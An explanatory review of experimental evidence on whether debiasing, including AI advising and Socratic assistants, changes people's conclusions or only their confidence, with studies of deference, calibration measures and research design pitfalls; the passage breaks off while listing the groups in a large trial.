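# Does AI debiasing change people's conclusions or only their confidence? The experimental evidence

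## What debiasing is and what it achieved before AI

Debiasing is any measure meant to reduce a systematic error in human judgment. Psychologists have worked on it for about half a century, using written instructions, courses, videos and games, and in the last few years researchers have begun to try AI systems. Some experiments test whether people reach better answers, others test whether people become less sure of answers that may be wrong, and quite a few measure something in between, such as how evenly people weigh evidence.

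*Reasons for Confidence* (1980), by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, included a quiz question about whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Suppose a student picks India and says she is 90% sure. A friend could remind her of a painting or a Latin lesson that makes her switch to the correct answer, Rome. Or he could get her to notice how little evidence she has, so that she keeps India but drops to 55%. She would still be wrong, but she would be less likely to bet money on her answer and more likely to look it up. An aid can provide either kind of help without the other. However, a friend who makes everybody doubt themselves will also make the students who correctly said Rome less confident.

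A bias is a tendency that consistently pushes judgment away from an objective standard, so random slips do not count. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives facts, rational behaviour, statistics and logic as examples of such standards. A person's conclusion is the answer or side she settles on (for example, India), and her confidence is the probability she attaches to that conclusion being right (for example, 90%). Accuracy is the share of conclusions that are correct. It applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and many of the questions people care about most do not. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she holds with 70% confidence will be correct.

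Good calibration does not require knowledge, since a student who flips a coin on every two-way question and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. Most people are overconfident, which means that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. Koriat and colleagues give typical figures from earlier research: people were right about 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident, and about 80% of the time when they were certain.

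Morewedge and colleagues sort debiasing methods into changing people's incentives, changing how a choice is presented, and training. The first two can be very effective at changing behaviour, without anyone having to change their mind. When school cafeterias halved the price of fresh fruit, sales rose fourfold. University employees were 36% more likely to get a flu shot when an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than when it gave them a link for making one. The research closest to current AI debiasing is narrower. It aims to change how a person thinks about a question, either through an instruction at the moment of judging or through training beforehand.

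### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people are overconfident because they pick an answer, look for reasons that support it, and overlook the other reasons. In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten two-choice questions and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was correct. For ten more questions, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers and rate the strength of each reason before choosing.

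A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, simplified the task. Everyone first answered thirty questions in the ordinary way. For the next thirty, they chose an answer and then wrote down reasons before stating their confidence. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

In the table, each arrow runs from the result for ordinary answering to the result for answering with reasons, and a star marks a statistically significant change. The calibration score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so zero is perfect.

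| What people wrote | People analysed | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7%* | 0.022 → 0.005* |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009* |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

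In the first experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8 when people listed reasons. Lower confidence accounted for 2.3 points of the change and more correct answers for 4.0. The rise in accuracy could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but the fall in confidence probably was not. The Brier score, which measures accuracy and calibration together, also improved. In the second experiment, the accuracy gains were tiny. The experiments show that listing reasons made people's confidence fit their knowledge better, but it is unclear whether it also made them right more often.

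Later researchers took up the finding that writing a reason in favour of an answer did nothing, while writing a reason against it helped. Koriat and colleagues explain this by saying that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so a request for one adds nothing. Other data from the first experiment fit that explanation. People's confidence in an answer correlated with the strength of the first reason they had written for it (0.66), but not with the strength of the first reason they had written for the rejected answer (0.00). The exercise seems to have lowered their confidence overall without teaching them which particular answers to doubt.

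The comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks. The calibration score improved by the same 0.006 whether people wrote only a reason against or one reason for and one against, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. The researchers also removed eleven of the 66 people in the "against" group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, which suggests that some people find it hard to argue against themselves even briefly. Putting them back in did not change the finding.

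Both experiments took a single session, and people had the instruction in front of them throughout, so the results provide no evidence about habits. The method also failed in at least one setting. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted how their own cases would go. Some of them listed reasons why they might not reach their goals, but this did not improve their calibration. The reason may be that lawyers have a stake in the outcome and often months of work behind the forecast, unlike people answering a question about the Sabines, but this is a guess.

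The approach got its usual name from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). The researchers started from an observation they credit to Francis Bacon, that people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue where they already have a view. The other examined how people check their impression of someone's personality. The usual mistake there is to ask questions that can only confirm the impression, such as asking a stranger about parties when you suspect they are an extravert. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

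The success here was a change in how people handled the evidence on the way to a conclusion. It differs from the success in the quiz experiments because a dispute over social policy has no answer key, so researchers can't score accuracy or calibration. The change should affect people's conclusions, but researchers would have to measure that separately. The people in these experiments also had the instruction fresh in mind, much like the volunteers in Oregon.

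Research on anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates toward it, provides better evidence that considering the opposite can change people's answers. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) gave experts such a number in a real-world setting. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it in their estimates. An estimate is a conclusion, so the technique changed what people concluded and not only how sure they were.

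All of this work assumes the same cause of overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* (2015) notes that much of the research attributes it to people seeking evidence for a hypothesis they favour, or giving that evidence too much weight. If that is right, the remedy is to have people consider the other evidence. This would do little for someone who is overconfident because she has not noticed that she has no evidence either way.

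### Guessing twice and averaging

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) used self-doubt for another purpose. They had people doubt their first estimate and make a second, then averaged the two. The method is modeled on the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's estimates is usually more accurate than the typical single estimate.

Averaging two guesses helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the true number is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is off by 15, no better on average than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 have errors of the same size, 10 and 20, but their average of 95 is off by only 5. If the second guess falls on the other side of the truth, it can be almost three times as far off as the first and the average will still beat the first guess. Self-doubt is supposed to help by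 making the second guess wrong in a different way from the first.

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students later guessed again. The other half followed four steps: assume the first guess is off, think of reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a new guess on that basis. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the students who followed the steps and by 0.3 points for those who just guessed again. Averaging a student's guess with another random student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points. About a quarter of the students who followed the steps ended up less accurate.

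People still cite this result as strong support for the four steps, but White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found that the advantage depends on how improvement is calculated. Students who guessed again without the steps repeated their first date about 20% of the time. Students who followed the steps almost never did, since the instructions told them to come up with something else. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median, the middle value. A repeated date gives an improvement of exactly zero, and if a student has enough zeros, the median tends to be zero too. This happened to 29 of the 51 students who guessed again without the steps. White and Antonakis instead compared the median error of each student's first guesses with the median error of the averages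 of their two guesses. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that sticking to one's first answer is real behavior and that a measure should reflect it. They granted that the extra benefit of the instruction depends on the measure. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from one person helps.

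The answers did improve slightly, from an error of about 131 years for the first guesses to about 126 for the averages. Almost all of this improvement came from the averaging, which produced an answer the student had never given. Students who followed the steps made second guesses that were 4.5 years closer to the truth than their first, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody asked the students how sure they were, so the experiment can't show whether their calibration changed.

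Averaging two of one's own estimates is also a procedure rather than a lesson, so how long its effect lasts is hardly an issue. People can repeat it on any new problem whose answer is a number, but they can't average answers such as India and Rome. Herzog and Hertwig report similar gains when people forecast the results of a Swiss election and made their second forecast from the point of view of somebody unlike themselves.

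### Training, and how much of it remains

An instruction helps only when somebody remembers to give it. Training aims to teach people to avoid the bias unprompted. Its early record was poor, and Morewedge and colleagues say that, before their own work, the evidence that it improves decisions in general was inconclusive. Weather forecasters, for instance, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

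Morewedge and colleagues tested two forms of training funded by a US intelligence research agency: a video of about 30 minutes and a computer game of about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions designed to elicit particular biases. After each of three levels, the player gets practice problems and feedback on how biased their choices were. The video explains the same biases with acted examples and gives no feedback. One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks), the bias blind spot (believing oneself less biased than others) and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Across both experiments, 481 people finished the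 laboratory sessions and 388 took a later test online.

Training that took an hour or less substantially reduced bias. Participants were tested before training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. The games cut biased answers by 46% and 32% at first, and by 35% and 24% at the later test. The videos cut them by 19% and 26% at first, and by 20% and 19% later.

Right after training, people who had watched the video were better than the game players at recognising biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59 in the first experiment. But the players committed fewer biases. Knowing what confirmation bias is and avoiding it are apparently separate skills, so a test that only checks whether people can repeat the lesson may not show whether an aid reduces bias.

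The training carried over to new kinds of problems. The researchers measured confirmation bias in six ways, only three of which the game taught. Two months later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught kinds (researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). They had improved by only 0.24 on the kinds they had practised, but the difference between the two gains disappears after adjusting for players' starting scores.

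The main weakness is that everyone got either the game or the video, with no untrained group for comparison. Part of the drop in bias may therefore come from taking similar tests three times. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The tests scored only people's answers, and nobody recorded how confident people were in them.

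Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, partly filled both gaps. Their participants were 290 graduate business students in Paris who had signed up for the game. In an ordinary class, with no mention of the training, each student solved a case modelled on the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger. The student runs a racing team and must decide whether to enter a race on a cold day. The story makes racing attractive, but the data, split across two graphs with different scales, show that engine failure is nearly certain. Some students happened to solve the case before their training session and others after it.

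Racing was the wrong choice, and 72.2% of the untrained students chose it, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier than among those who had trained within the last eleven days. Trained students were also less confident in their choices, by about 0.4 of a step on a seven-step scale from 50% to 100%. So the training changed both answers and confidence on a problem unlike anything in the game, and the drop in confidence did not explain the better choices. In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, and about as many against it.

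Most of the trained students still got the answer wrong. Sellier and colleagues report only an average drop in confidence, so it is unclear whether the students who wrongly raced lost more confidence than those who rightly withdrew, and calibration depends on that difference. The students also picked their own training dates, so keener students may have signed up for earlier sessions. That explanation is less likely because the gap was wider, 48.0% against 72.7%, among students who trained within three days before or after the case.

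The longest-lasting effects in this literature come from much more training. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 undergraduates through a semester, 113 in a critical-thinking class and 284 in other philosophy classes. The critical-thinking class taught five rules: do not infer a cause from a correlation alone, expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, ignore unrecoverable costs, compare an option with its best alternative, and do not expect chance to even itself out. Students first met each rule in an easy case and committed themselves to it, with a rhyme to remember it by ("Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls"). For the rest of the semester, they practised spotting cases where the rule applied but would not naturally occur to them.

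The test gave students some facts and a conclusion, and they rated from 1 to 7 how much reason the facts gave them to accept it. In one item, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. The facts support this only weakly, because there is nothing to compare the fall with. Over the semester, the trained students' average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.7, while the other students' average stayed around 4.6. On unrecoverable costs, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, and the other students' average did not change. The effects on four of the five rules ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations. Bishop and colleagues estimate that successful debiasing usually has an effect of about 0.5, usually measured within a few weeks. Students did not improve on the fifth rule, which was about chance, probably because they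 already did well on it.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the students took a test with new problems. The researchers again report effects above 0.8 for the same four rules, but those figures combine all three tests. Based on the averages and spreads at sixteen months alone, the gap between the groups is about 0.6 standard deviations for the rule on extreme results and roughly 1.0 to 1.5 for the others. Those are still large gaps for a class that had ended more than a year before. But only 28 of the 94 had taken the class, and students who liked it may have been more likely to respond.

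To check whether the class had just taught students to give everything a low mark, the researchers included a version of the Moldova item which added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. This comparison gives some reason to credit the law, and trained students rated this version about as highly after the class as before. They seem to have learned to tell the two cases apart, though those who came back for the last test became slightly more sceptical on another item.

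Other problems are harder to dismiss. Students chose their own classes rather than being randomly assigned. The two groups started at the same level, so the critical-thinking students were probably not better reasoners to begin with, but they may have been more eager to improve. One of the researchers taught the class, every test had the same format, and each test had only one question per rule. The ratings moved towards the correct answers, and in that sense the class changed conclusions. Nobody asked the students how sure they were of their ratings, so it is unknown whether they also became better calibrated.

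### From instructions to AI systems

A semester of teaching is expensive. Telling people to consider the opposite costs nothing, but they find it hard to do. A language model could help because it can produce a reason against almost anything in seconds. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried the instruction on the models themselves. When asked about the theory that too much choice makes people unhappy, ChatGPT at first explained the effect and the evidence for it. It brought up the failed replications after the follow-up "could you be wrong?" Experiments on people are needed to find out whether a counter-argument from a machine has the same effect on a person as one she thinks of herself.

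The AI aids in those experiments come in five main kinds. Advising assistants give their own answer, usually with an explanation. Asking assistants ask the person questions and withhold their own answer. Some systems argue against whatever view the person or group favours. Mapping tools diagram claims and reasons, as students in argument-mapping courses learned to do by hand. Mediating systems use what the members of a group have written to draft statements that they might all accept.

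## How to test whether the answer or only the confidence changed

The same basic experiment works for all five kinds of aid:

1. Each person answers some questions alone and states how confident they are in each answer. With two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%.
2. A random draw decides who gets the aid. Everyone else spends the same amount of time without it.
3. Everyone answers the same questions again and states their confidence again.
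4. The researcher sorts each pair of answers into one of four transitions (right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong to wrong) and calculates the average change in confidence for each.
5. Days or weeks later, everyone answers new questions of the same kind without the aid.

It is hard to know what effect an AI's advice had without a record of the person's first answer. If a student answers Rome after reading the advice and nobody asked her beforehand, she may have thought so all along. A recorded first answer also lets researchers work out how well she could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results of people using AI advice with those of the people alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of what both knew.

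Participants must be randomly assigned to answer with or without the aid because people change their answers when asked twice, even without help. The students in Herzog and Hertwig's study did so for most of their estimates of historical dates. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all of these changes to the aid.

Tracking who switched between right and wrong answers can reveal effects that overall accuracy doesn't, since an aid that corrects 15 people and misleads 15 others leaves accuracy unchanged. Confidence changes matter just as much, because they show whether people who stayed wrong lost more confidence than people who stayed right.

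Comparing confidence within a transition can mislead, because the aid affects who ends up in each one. Suppose 40 people start out wrong, 20 of them 60% confident and 20 of them 90% confident, and the aid corrects only the 20 who were less confident. Those who are still wrong have an average confidence of 90%, compared with 75% in a similar group that had no aid and didn't change. The aid seems to have made mistaken people more confident, although nobody who stayed wrong changed their confidence. It is safer to compare everyone who started out wrong and got the aid with everyone who started out wrong and didn't, because the aid can't have influenced their first answers.

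*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people switched between right and wrong answers when using a real aid, as do some studies of AI debate. The 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed each one with a chatbot. They changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and kept it in 99% of those they began with a right one. These figures are excellent, but the researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong and had instructed it to argue for the correct answer. Nobody who started out right had to resist bad advice, so the 99% is little evidence of whether they could have.

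Asking people how confident they are can change their answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people hard questions about films and let them decline to answer. People who had no AI and no money at stake said "I don't know" 36% and 44% of the time in the first two experiments, 17% in the third, which asked for confidence after every question, and 32% in the fourth, which didn't. The researchers suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing. One precaution is to include a group that isn't asked about confidence.

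### Belief switch and belief shift

The four transitions can be measured only for questions with known correct answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that also work for opinions. A belief switch is a move from one side of a question to the other. A belief shift is how far a belief moves towards or away from the AI's side, whether or not the person changes sides.

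In one experiment, 304 people in the United States each rated 24 claims, half of them factual and half opinions from an online forum. They rated each claim on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). They could not leave it at 50%, so they had to take a side. Then they read a short AI-written response and set the slider again, with their first position still marked.

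To calculate the measures, subtract 50 from each slider position and call the results *x*₁ (before) and *x*₂ (after). The sign now gives the person's side and the size gives the strength of the belief. Let *a* be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

- switch = 1 if *x*₁ × *x*₂ is negative, and 0 otherwise
- shift = *a* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, so *x*₁ is 20, and the AI opposes the claim. If she ends at 55%, *x*₂ is 5, so she has not switched and her shift is −1 × (5 − 20) = 15. If she ends at 40%, *x*₂ is −10, so she has switched and her shift is 30.

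Wu and colleagues then put every response into one of five categories:

| Category | What the person does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Starts on the other side from the AI and crosses over | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Starts on the AI's side and becomes surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Starts on the other side, stays there, and becomes less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Sets the slider to the same position | 22.1% |
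| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's side | 19.3% |

In 37.7% of responses, people moved towards the AI without changing sides, almost twice the share in which they changed sides. An experiment that counted only changed answers would have missed most of the AI's influence.

People moved away from the AI in almost a fifth of responses, partly because they misread which side it was on about 10% of the time. When Wu and colleagues used the side people thought the AI had taken, that share fell to 12.2%. Some of the rest may be noise, since moving the slider by a single point counted and moves of more than 25 points away from the AI were rare.

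The six versions of the AI response combined either little or a lot of supporting detail with a hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or highly confident ("undoubtedly") tone. More detail roughly doubled the odds that a belief was reversed, and so did a neutral tone compared with a hesitant one. Highly confident responses moved beliefs further than hesitant ones (13.2 points against 10.6) but did not reverse significantly more of them. Neutral responses moved beliefs furthest, by 15.6 points on average, and reversed the most.

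A researcher who looked only at reversals would wrongly conclude that a highly confident tone has no effect, because it does change how sure people are. Wu and colleagues think that overconfident language discourages people from changing sides. They may be right, but their analysis compared each other tone only with the hesitant one, so it didn't directly test neutral messages against highly confident ones.

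A shift towards the AI is an improvement only if the AI is right. The AI was always right on the factual claims, although nobody told the participants this, and the share of correct answers rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The study had no group without AI responses, so some of that rise might have come from participants thinking about the claims a second time.

### The Brier score and a worked example

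Researchers often combine accuracy and confidence in the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.2² = 0.04 if she is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if she is wrong. Because the error is squared, a person who has a 70% chance of being right gets her best expected score by reporting 70%. Researchers can therefore pay people according to the score without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

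Suppose 100 people each answer a different two-choice question. Sixty of them are right, and all of them are 80% confident. Their score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Three aids then have different effects:

| | Right answers | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Aid A | 60 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Aid B | 80 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Aid C | 60 | 95% | 0.3625 |

Aid A changes no answers and lowers everyone's confidence to match their accuracy. This is close to what happened when Koriat and colleagues had people write down reasons against their own answers. Aid B corrects 20 answers. Aid C changes no answers and makes everyone more confident, which makes the score worse.

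If everyone has the same confidence *c* and a share *a* of the answers is right, the score equals (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term is the calibration error, which Aid A reduces from 0.04 to zero. The second term depends only on accuracy and stays at 0.24 as long as 60 people are right, so no uniform change in confidence can lower the score further.

An aid can score better if it lowers the confidence of the people who are wrong. Suppose an aid changes no answers, leaves the 60 people who are right at 80%, and brings the 40 who are wrong down to 50%. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.124, which is better than Aid B's. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove that conclusions improved, and researchers should always report accuracy and average confidence with it.

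Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, which is separate from calibration. The 2026 paper *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. It describes this person as having high sensitivity, because the ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but terrible calibration. A debiasing aid's effect on sensitivity can be measured by comparing how much confidence changed in people who were right and in people who were wrong.

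### When people just copy the AI

Suppose Aid B is replaced with an AI that answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly and reports 80% confidence each time. If everybody copies its answers and its confidence, they get 80 answers right at 80% confidence, with a Brier score of 0.16. These figures are the same as Aid B's, although nobody has reasoned any better.

This is deference, adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without checking the reasoning. Deference can be a sensible way for people to get right answers when the AI is more accurate than they are, but it is not debiasing, and it leaves them vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

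The transitions can provide limited evidence. The table is based on the assumptions that Aid B only corrects mistakes and that the AI is equally accurate on the questions people got right and the ones they got wrong.

| Transition | Aid B | Copying the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 60 | 48 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong to right | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong to wrong | 20 | 8 |

The 12 people who gave up a right answer may have been copying the AI. However, copying would produce the same transitions as Aid B if all 20 of the AI's mistakes fell on questions that people had already got wrong, so you can't always tell from the transitions alone whether people copied. Three other sources of evidence can help.

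#### Cases where the AI is wrong

In the example, the AI answers 20 questions wrong. People who copy it also get all 20 wrong, including 12 they had answered correctly before. People who check the reasoning should keep their correct answers on at least some of those 12.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two rates to measure whether people changed their answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who correct themselves, out of those who were wrong at first when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer, out of those who were right at first when the AI was wrong. Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, someone who ignores it scores the reverse, and a good aid should produce high scores on both. The rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell in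 those cases whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes.

Reliance figures from different papers may not be comparable, because definitions vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, covers three competing schemes. If a person's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong but the person's final answer is right, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as beneficial under-reliance, and the third leaves it out.

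Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran the test with 359 people and seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to randomly give either the right answer or the tempting one. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

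The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have reported a gain of about five points. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice (93% against 80%), which suggests some checking, but the difference is small for problems that a person can verify with simple arithmetic.

Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was almost always wrong, so copying it could not be mistaken for sensible delegation. Their questions concerned minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which language models can rarely learn from text. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI and with no money at stake got 28% of the questions right and were 30% confident on average. With the AI available, they got 10% right and were 76% confident.

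This design makes deference easy to see, but it can't show whether AI help does more good than harm in ordinary use, where most advice may be right. An evaluation of a real aid should include the aid's mistakes at about their usual rate, plus enough extra ones to measure how people respond to them, but not so many that people learn to distrust the aid.

#### Comparison with the AI alone

If 80% of people's final answers are right and the AI alone also gets 80%, there is no evidence that the people contributed anything. If the people reach 85%, they must have known when to overrule the AI, or the discussion must have produced something neither had at the start.

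Most experiments omit the comparison with the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results came with a score for the AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the AI's own score was available, people with AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. So an improvement over people working alone is generally weak evidence that human and machine reasoning have added to each other.

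The results vary widely between experiments, and they cover speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. If an aid only asks questions, researchers can still make the comparison by having the underlying model answer the same questions by itself.

#### Performance once the AI is gone

People who only copied the AI's answers should fall back to 60 right answers once the AI is removed, while people who learned to reason better should keep some of their gain. Removing the AI can also reveal a loss. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

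Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the same pattern within 15 minutes. In their second experiment, people solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had started with GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for those who never had it. For reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. The comparison groups had more practice working unaided, which may explain some of the gap.

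Rani and colleagues ran a longer test, lasting four weeks. Participants were about 21 points more accurate while talking to the chatbot than before talking to it. But right after the last session, they were 15.3 points less accurate on new items than they had been right after the first. Almost all of the drop came from failing to spot fake items. The study had no group without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could have caused the drop. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, also fell, but by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

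Some results are null or positive. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making* (2025), a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, people worked on several problems with AI and then two new ones without it. The trial found no significant difference between the groups on the new problems. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), less educated people who had used an AI on a task did modestly better on follow-up questions without it, and no group showed signs of harm. The researchers call this carry-over rather than learning, because the questions were about the task people had just finished and came immediately afterwards. To show learning, a retest needs to come after a delay and use new problems that call for the same skill.

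People can fail a retest even if they were reasoning, not copying, when they used the aid. A student whose friend reminds her of a Latin lesson about the Sabines may reason her way to the answer "Rome" and still do no better on the next question. The retest measures whether the aid taught people something. Whether they follow the AI's mistakes is a better test of whether they were thinking while they used it.

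### Other ways to get a misleading result

#### Unequal dropout

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each group. This is a risk with AI aids because they take time. In the BIT trial, 94% of the people without AI finished, compared with 65% of those whose AI asked them to reflect.

Suppose all 100 people in the comparison group finish and 60 are right, while only 70 of the 100 people with the aid finish and 49 are right. Among those who finish, accuracy is 60% without the aid and 70% with it. If the 30 who left would all have been wrong, accuracy with the aid would be 49% for the full group. If they would all have been right, it would be 79%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the aid helped.

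Researchers can create the same problem when they exclude people. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who understood fractions. But people with the AI could pass by copying, so 185 of 191 stayed in, compared with 120 of 163 without it. The weakest people were removed from the group without the AI but stayed in the other. The gap on the final problems was 17 points. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had the AI. They kept about 88% of one group and 87% of the other, and the gap fell to six points. The two experiments differed in other ways, but much of the original gap probably came from the exclusion rule.

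Wu and colleagues removed ten people who got less than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always correct on those claims, so this rule may have removed some of the people who resisted the AI most. The general remedy is to base exclusions on information collected before the AI aid is introduced, and to report how many people in each group started and finished.

#### Questions with no correct answer

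Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score don't work for a question such as whether a policy is fair. Switches and shifts still work, but they measure influence, which can be good or bad. On the opinion claims, Wu and colleagues had the AI support each person's view half of the time and oppose it the other half. Agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. The AI's side depended on what the person already thought, not on the merits of the opinion, so the rise is hard to call an improvement.

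Researchers can test whether an aid persuades people or helps them think by varying which side it presents first. If people move towards whichever side the aid argues for, it is persuading them. An aid that helps people think should have a similar effect on their final views whichever side it presents first.

Researchers can also check whether people's views are consistent with each other. BIT asked about two versions of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma in which killing one person saves five. In one version a woman diverts a train, and in the other a man pushes somebody off a bridge. People who give the same verdict on both are applying one principle to both cases. But as BIT points out, there are philosophical reasons to treat the cases differently, so more agreement between the two answers does not necessarily mean better thinking.

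#### Participants who guess what the experimenter wants

In a before-and-after experiment, a person who answers a question, reads a message from an AI and then sees the same question again can easily guess that the researchers expect a change. She may move the slider to be helpful, especially if her old answer is still marked on the screen. This is more likely to produce small shifts in confidence than switches between answers, because she can go from 70% to 65% without changing her conclusion.

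A comparison group that reads an unrelated message between the two answers would show how much responses change just because someone asks again, but it would not remove the pressure to agree with an AI that has clearly taken a side. Paying people for accuracy can reduce that pressure. In the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues that measured confidence, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. On average, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for people with nothing at stake, and got 17% right instead of 10%. The money therefore reduced deference a little, but most of the deference seems to have been sincere.

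The most convincing solution is to measure the effect where people don't expect to be tested, as Sellier and colleagues did with the racing case. Students who don't know they are still in an experiment have no reason to please the experimenter.

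## Assistants that advise and assistants that only ask questions

A language model can help with a decision in two basic ways. It can recommend an option and explain why, as chatbots normally do. Or a developer can instruct it to withhold its answer and ask questions, such as what the person is assuming or how someone who disagrees would see the matter. Researchers often call the second kind a Socratic assistant, after Socrates, who taught by questioning.

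People may copy an assistant's advice without thinking, as Marcoccia and colleagues found when AI advice led people to answer more questions and get fewer of them right. An assistant that only asks questions gives people nothing to copy, but it may be of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer and can't work it out.

### The largest direct comparison

In August 2025, BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of scenarios built around known biases. A random draw put them into four groups:

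- **No AI:** people answered alone.
- **Optional advice:** people could click to chat with an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast language model from Google.
- **Advice:** people had to send the same assistant at least one message before answering.
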